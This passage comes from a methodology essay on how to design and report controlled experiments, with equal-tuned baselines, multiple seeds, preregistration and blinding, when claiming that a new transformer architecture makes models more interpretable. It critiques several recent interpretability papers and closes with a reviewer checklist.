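Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Training a 5-million-parameter model on 500 million tokens therefore takes about 6 × (5 × 10⁶) × (5 × 10⁸) = 1.5 × 10¹⁶ operations, or about 300 seconds at an assumed speed of 5 × 10¹³ operations per second.

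| Parameters | Tuning runs | Final runs | Time per run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 15 | 15 | 5 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| 20 million | 15 | 15 | 20 minutes | 10 hours |
| Both | 30 | 30 | | 12.5 hours |

The speed is the least certain assumption. Small models often leave much of an accelerator idle. At a tenth of the assumed speed, the plan would take more than five days unless several runs share the accelerator.

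The rule of six operations also leaves out some of the computation. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) adds 12LdN operations per token for attention, where L is the number of layers, d the width and N the sequence length. The matrix that turns the last layer's output into token scores adds more. With sequences of 512 tokens and a vocabulary of 4,096, these two additions raise the total to about 16 hours. A vocabulary of 50,000 would be a poor choice, because the smaller model's output matrix alone would have 12.8 million weights.

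Better tuning also takes more runs. With one seed per learning rate, the search may settle on a slightly wrong rate. Using three seeds would add 60 runs and double the total. If the best rate is at the edge of the range, testing two more rates for every variant and size takes another 2.5 hours.

The two sizes also differ in training tokens per parameter, with 100 for the small models and 25 for the large ones. Training the large models on 2 billion tokens would remove this difference but bring the total to 42.5 hours.

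### The order of the work

1. Write down the measure, the expected difference and the analysis.
2. Put all three variants in one program, with a switch for each change. With both switches off, check that the program gives the same outputs as a standard transformer with the same weights.
3. Do all the tuning, then train the final baseline models and calculate how much their scores vary between seeds.
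4. Train the final intermediate and new models, and save every model's starting weights as an untrained control.
5. Replace the models' names with random numbers and run the same measuring program on all of them.
6. Reduce each model to one score, restore the names, and compare the five scores of one variant with the five of another.

For the first step, the researcher might write: "The share of heads that pass one of four fixed tests for a role will be at least 10 percentage points higher in the new models than in the standard ones, at both sizes." *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) explains that without such a record, researchers make their decisions implicitly, guided by the data they have already seen. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) suggests also listing the hyperparameter values the search will cover.

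The record should list any pilot models, including those used to set the thresholds for the four tests. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) calls for this history because, when experiments take little effort, researchers may try many designs that readers never see. Here too, at five minutes a run, a researcher could try 100 designs in just over eight hours and report only the best.

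Training the baseline first lets researchers correct the number of seeds before seeing any final scores for the new design. If the scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, five runs per group have about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 9 points. If the standard deviation is 8 points instead, detecting a difference of 10 points takes about ten runs per group, which adds 30 runs and a little over six hours.

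Hiding the models' names matters most when human raters check the program's verdicts. The raters might look at ten heads from each of 36 models, 30 final and six untrained, which takes six hours at a minute per head. The attention patterns may still reveal the design, so it is worth asking the raters afterwards to guess which heads came from the new models. If they guess much better than chance, they could recognize the design without the names.

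### Reading three possible outcomes

The invented table below gives the average share of readable heads over five runs.

| Outcome | Parameters | Standard | Intermediate | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second change matters | 5 million | 25% | 27% | 42% |
| | 20 million | 31% | 32% | 45% |
| First change is enough | 5 million | 25% | 40% | 42% |
| | 20 million | 31% | 44% | 45% |
| Baseline has the property too | 5 million | 41% | 43% | 42% |
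| | 20 million | 44% | 44% | 45% |

The new models score the same in all three outcomes, so a researcher who had trained only those couldn't tell the outcomes apart.

With a standard deviation of 5 points between seeds, the 95% interval for a difference extends about 7 points either way. If the second change matters, the new models lead the standard ones by 17 points at the small size and 14 at the large one, both clearly above zero. The 3-point drop between sizes is well within the noise. The first change adds only 1 or 2 points, which could also be noise. The researcher can therefore credit the gain to adding the second change to a model that already has the first, but can't tell whether the second would work alone, because no model has only that change.

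If the first change is enough, the researcher can drop the second and has a simpler architecture to report.

If the baseline has the property too, the new models lead by 1 point at each size, with an interval from −6 to 8 points. This makes a lead of more than about 8 points unlikely, but it doesn't prove that the architectures are equal. The readable heads are then a finding about small transformers trained on this text, not about the new attention rule. If the untrained models also scored around 40%, even that finding would be in doubt.

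In their Dual-Stream experiments, Kerce and Fox multiplied the attention scores of trained models by up to 16 before the softmax, which makes each head attend almost entirely to one token. The loss rose by 16% (from 1.84 to 2.14) in the version they recommend, which restricts how heads exchange information. It rose by 20% (from 1.80 to 2.16) without the restriction and by 27% with a stricter one. They suggest that this robustness shows the architectures have learned discrete algorithms. The restriction doesn't explain the robustness, because the models without it held up nearly as well. All these versions had a frozen token stream, so it remains unknown whether a plain transformer would do as well.

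### Claims that need no baseline

An existence claim, such as "this model contains an induction head" or "a transformer can learn this task without feed-forward layers", needs only one example. It still needs sound measurement, including random controls.

Properties guaranteed by the design don't need a baseline either. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways to impose an interpretability constraint. Building it into the architecture guarantees it for every input, even inputs unlike the training data, while adding it to the loss only encourages it. A guarantee requires a proof and a check that the code matches the equations. But it covers only what the equations state, and a paper's main claim often goes further.

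The third case is a report explicitly labeled as exploratory. A researcher can describe a new model, note that its heads look unusually readable, and propose the architecture as a possible cause for others to test.

### What bounded values guarantee

*Legible-by-Construction* (Oskin, 2026) passes the values in each attention head through a sigmoid, so every value lies between 0 and 1. In another version, each head computes two sets of such values, A and B, and uses A × B and A × (1 − B) as its values. These products read as "A and B" and "A but not B". Both properties hold for any weights, so they need no baseline.

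The design does not guarantee that a value channel (one coordinate of a head's values) detects anything a person could name. Oskin calls a channel selective if it varies with context and is within 0.1 of 0 or 1 on more than half of tokens. Between 38% and 62% of channels met this standard, depending on the variant.

To compare predictive ability, Oskin trained a standard baseline with 125 million parameters on the same text as the new models, with the same optimiser and schedule. The models that combine the new attention with similar feed-forward layers scored between 24.5% and 26.6% on predicting the last word of a passage, and the baseline scored 25.4%. With one seed per model, these scores support a claim of roughly equal performance. But the selectivity score is undefined for a standard head, whose values have no upper or lower limit, so the paper doesn't show that the new heads are more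 readable. One test that works for both is to show raters the tokens on which a channel is highest and ask them to predict where else it will be high.

The training objective also changed, with penalties that pushed the values towards 0, towards whichever of 0 and 1 was nearer, or both. Every attention variant in the results had at least one of these penalties. Oskin also reports models with no penalty on the feed-forward layers, and at most 1% of those layers' A and B inputs were selective. With only the penalty that favours values near 0 or 1, 11% to 25% were selective. Almost all the selectivity in these layers therefore depends on the training objective, partly because the penalty rewards what the score measures.

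Like the new model, the baseline has readable units. Both continue "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst". In the baseline, one feed-forward unit promotes superlatives and ranks "worst" second among all tokens, while another promotes words such as "hell" and "dead". In the new model, a superlative unit ranks "worst" ninth and a negation unit ranks it 39th. Oskin acknowledges that the baseline's units are readable and argues that the new design also reveals the operation behind each unit. It does, but knowing the operation can still leave a unit unexplained. The new model's superlative unit computes "one kind of determiner but not another", and Oskin does not claim to know why that produces superlatives.

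An earlier paper on the feed-forward layers alone, *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026), shows that such a guarantee can mean little after training. Each logical unit again computes A × B and A × (1 − B), but in layers after the first, B averaged about 0.5 and carried little information. If B is always 0.5, both products equal A/2, so the unit's outputs vary only with A. Oskin found fewer than ten units in the 12-layer model that strictly used both inputs.

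### What an exact decomposition guarantees

Madsen and colleagues place a concept module between a model's last layer and its output. The module splits the hidden state h into three parts. The first, k, is a weighted sum of vectors for about 33,000 labelled concepts. The second, u, is a similar sum for concepts that the model learns without labels. The remainder is ε = h − k − u. Because the output layer is linear, the score of token y is exactly

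ℓ_y = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

where W_y is the output vector for that token. This lets a reader calculate how much each concept contributed to a prediction.

The equation holds for any k and u, even random ones, because the remainder ε makes up the difference. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that most of a model's prediction could come from ε, which would leave the decomposition exact but practically meaningless. The share of the prediction that comes from concepts is therefore more informative. In their 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, this share was 88% after the second stage of training, but that includes both labelled and unlabelled concepts.

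The module also failed at first to make steering, which adds a concept's vector to the hidden state so that the model writes about that concept, better than prompting. On a score out of 2 that combines the presence of the concept with the quality of the text, steering reached 1.020 and asking for the concept in the prompt reached 1.156. About a third of concepts never became active. Madsen and colleagues attributed this to the lack of steering during training and added training phases that included it. In two runs that otherwise used the same recipe, the added phases raised the score from 1.088 to 1.189. This controlled comparison shows an effect of training, and that the architecture alone did not produce good steering.

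The baselines in this study are better than most. The researchers trained two kinds of language model, one that predicts the next token and one that fills in masked tokens, each with and without the module. All runs used the same data, optimiser and schedule. But the comparison with the baselines covers only loss. The four interpretability measures apply only to models with the module, where they improve as training compute grows. This supports a claim about how such models change with scale, but doesn't show that they are more interpretable than standard models, in which concepts might also become easier to find with scale. To compare their interpretability, one could fit vectors for the same labelled concepts to the baseline's hidden states and have the same judge score them.

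| | Legible-by-Construction | Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed by the design | Values between 0 and 1; "and" and "but not" forms | Exact split of each token's score |
| Depends on training | Whether channels are selective and have a nameable meaning | Share carried by concepts; whether steering works |
| Baseline | Standard model, one seed | Both kinds of model without the module, at several sizes |
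| Compared with the baseline on | Predictive ability, plus one worked example | Loss |

A small study of the concept module would be awkward because the module makes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model. The researcher would have to use far fewer concepts or give the baseline many extra weights.

### Whether controls slow exploration

If every interesting model needed 60 runs, researchers would explore fewer designs. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) similarly warns that if preregistration becomes prestigious, supervisors may steer students away from exploration and towards confirmatory work, which tests a hypothesis stated in advance.

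Only papers that make causal claims need full controls, so reviewers don't have to put that burden on every paper. *Preregistering NLP Research* likewise holds that exploratory work needs no preregistration, and recommends marking which parts of a study are exploratory. These labels matter because presenting an exploratory finding as confirmatory leads to overconfidence even when nobody intended to mislead, as *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) points out.

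Controls can also save time. Tuning a small baseline takes 25 minutes under the assumptions above. If the best of those five models already has as many readable heads as the new one, the researcher has a good reason to study something else before spending weeks on the new model's circuits.

*Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) objects to the distinction between confirmatory and exploratory results. It argues that if "confirmatory" just means "preregistered", it is circular to say that preregistration makes results more credible by marking them as confirmatory. It also argues that what a researcher knew before the analysis need not affect how well the data support a hypothesis. The second point has some force, but the number of measures the researcher tried matters, and readers usually can't see it. Fresh seeds help on either view because, although the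 idea may have come from a single striking model, the final runs test it on models that were not used to form it.

### Matching the sentence to the evidence

Each row below assumes that the measurement is sound and gives the strongest sentence that the evidence supports.

| Evidence in hand | Strongest sentence |
|---|---|
| One new model, inspected | "This model contains 20 heads with a readable role." |
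| One new model, with ablations and random controls | "In this model, the behaviour depends on these heads." |
| A proof from the equations | "Every model of this design has values between 0 and 1." |
| Five seeds of the new design | "Models of this design tend to have readable heads under this recipe." |
| A new model and a released one with another recipe | "These two models differ, and architecture is one possible reason." |
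| One new model and one baseline with the same recipe | "These two models differ, because of either the architecture or the seed." |
| Five seeds of each, tuned equally, at one size | "Together, these changes increase the share of readable heads at this size and under this recipe." |
| The same, with an intermediate variant that differs from the new model by one change | "Given the first change, the second causes the increase at this size and under this recipe." |
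| The same at two sizes, with a clear effect at both | "Given the first change, the second causes the increase at these sizes and under this recipe." |
| Five seeds of each, with similar scores | "Both designs have readable heads, and any advantage of the new one is probably below 8 points." |

The choice of verb matters as much as the qualifiers. "Yields", "enables" and "leads to" all imply causation, and so does a title such as "Readable heads through gated attention". A qualifier in the limitations section doesn't correct an unsupported causal claim in the abstract.

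### Questions for a reviewer

- Does the abstract claim that a property exists, that a design guarantees it, or that a change causes it?
- Is there a standard-attention model trained on the same data for the same number of tokens, and did it get as much tuning?
- Did the researchers apply the interpretability measure to the baseline, or compare only loss and accuracy?
- Can the measure give a meaningful score for a standard model at all?
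- What does an untrained model score?
- How many independently trained models are behind each average?
- Did the training objective change along with the architecture?
- Which variant separates the change that gets the credit from the others?
- How many designs and measures did the researchers try before settling on these?
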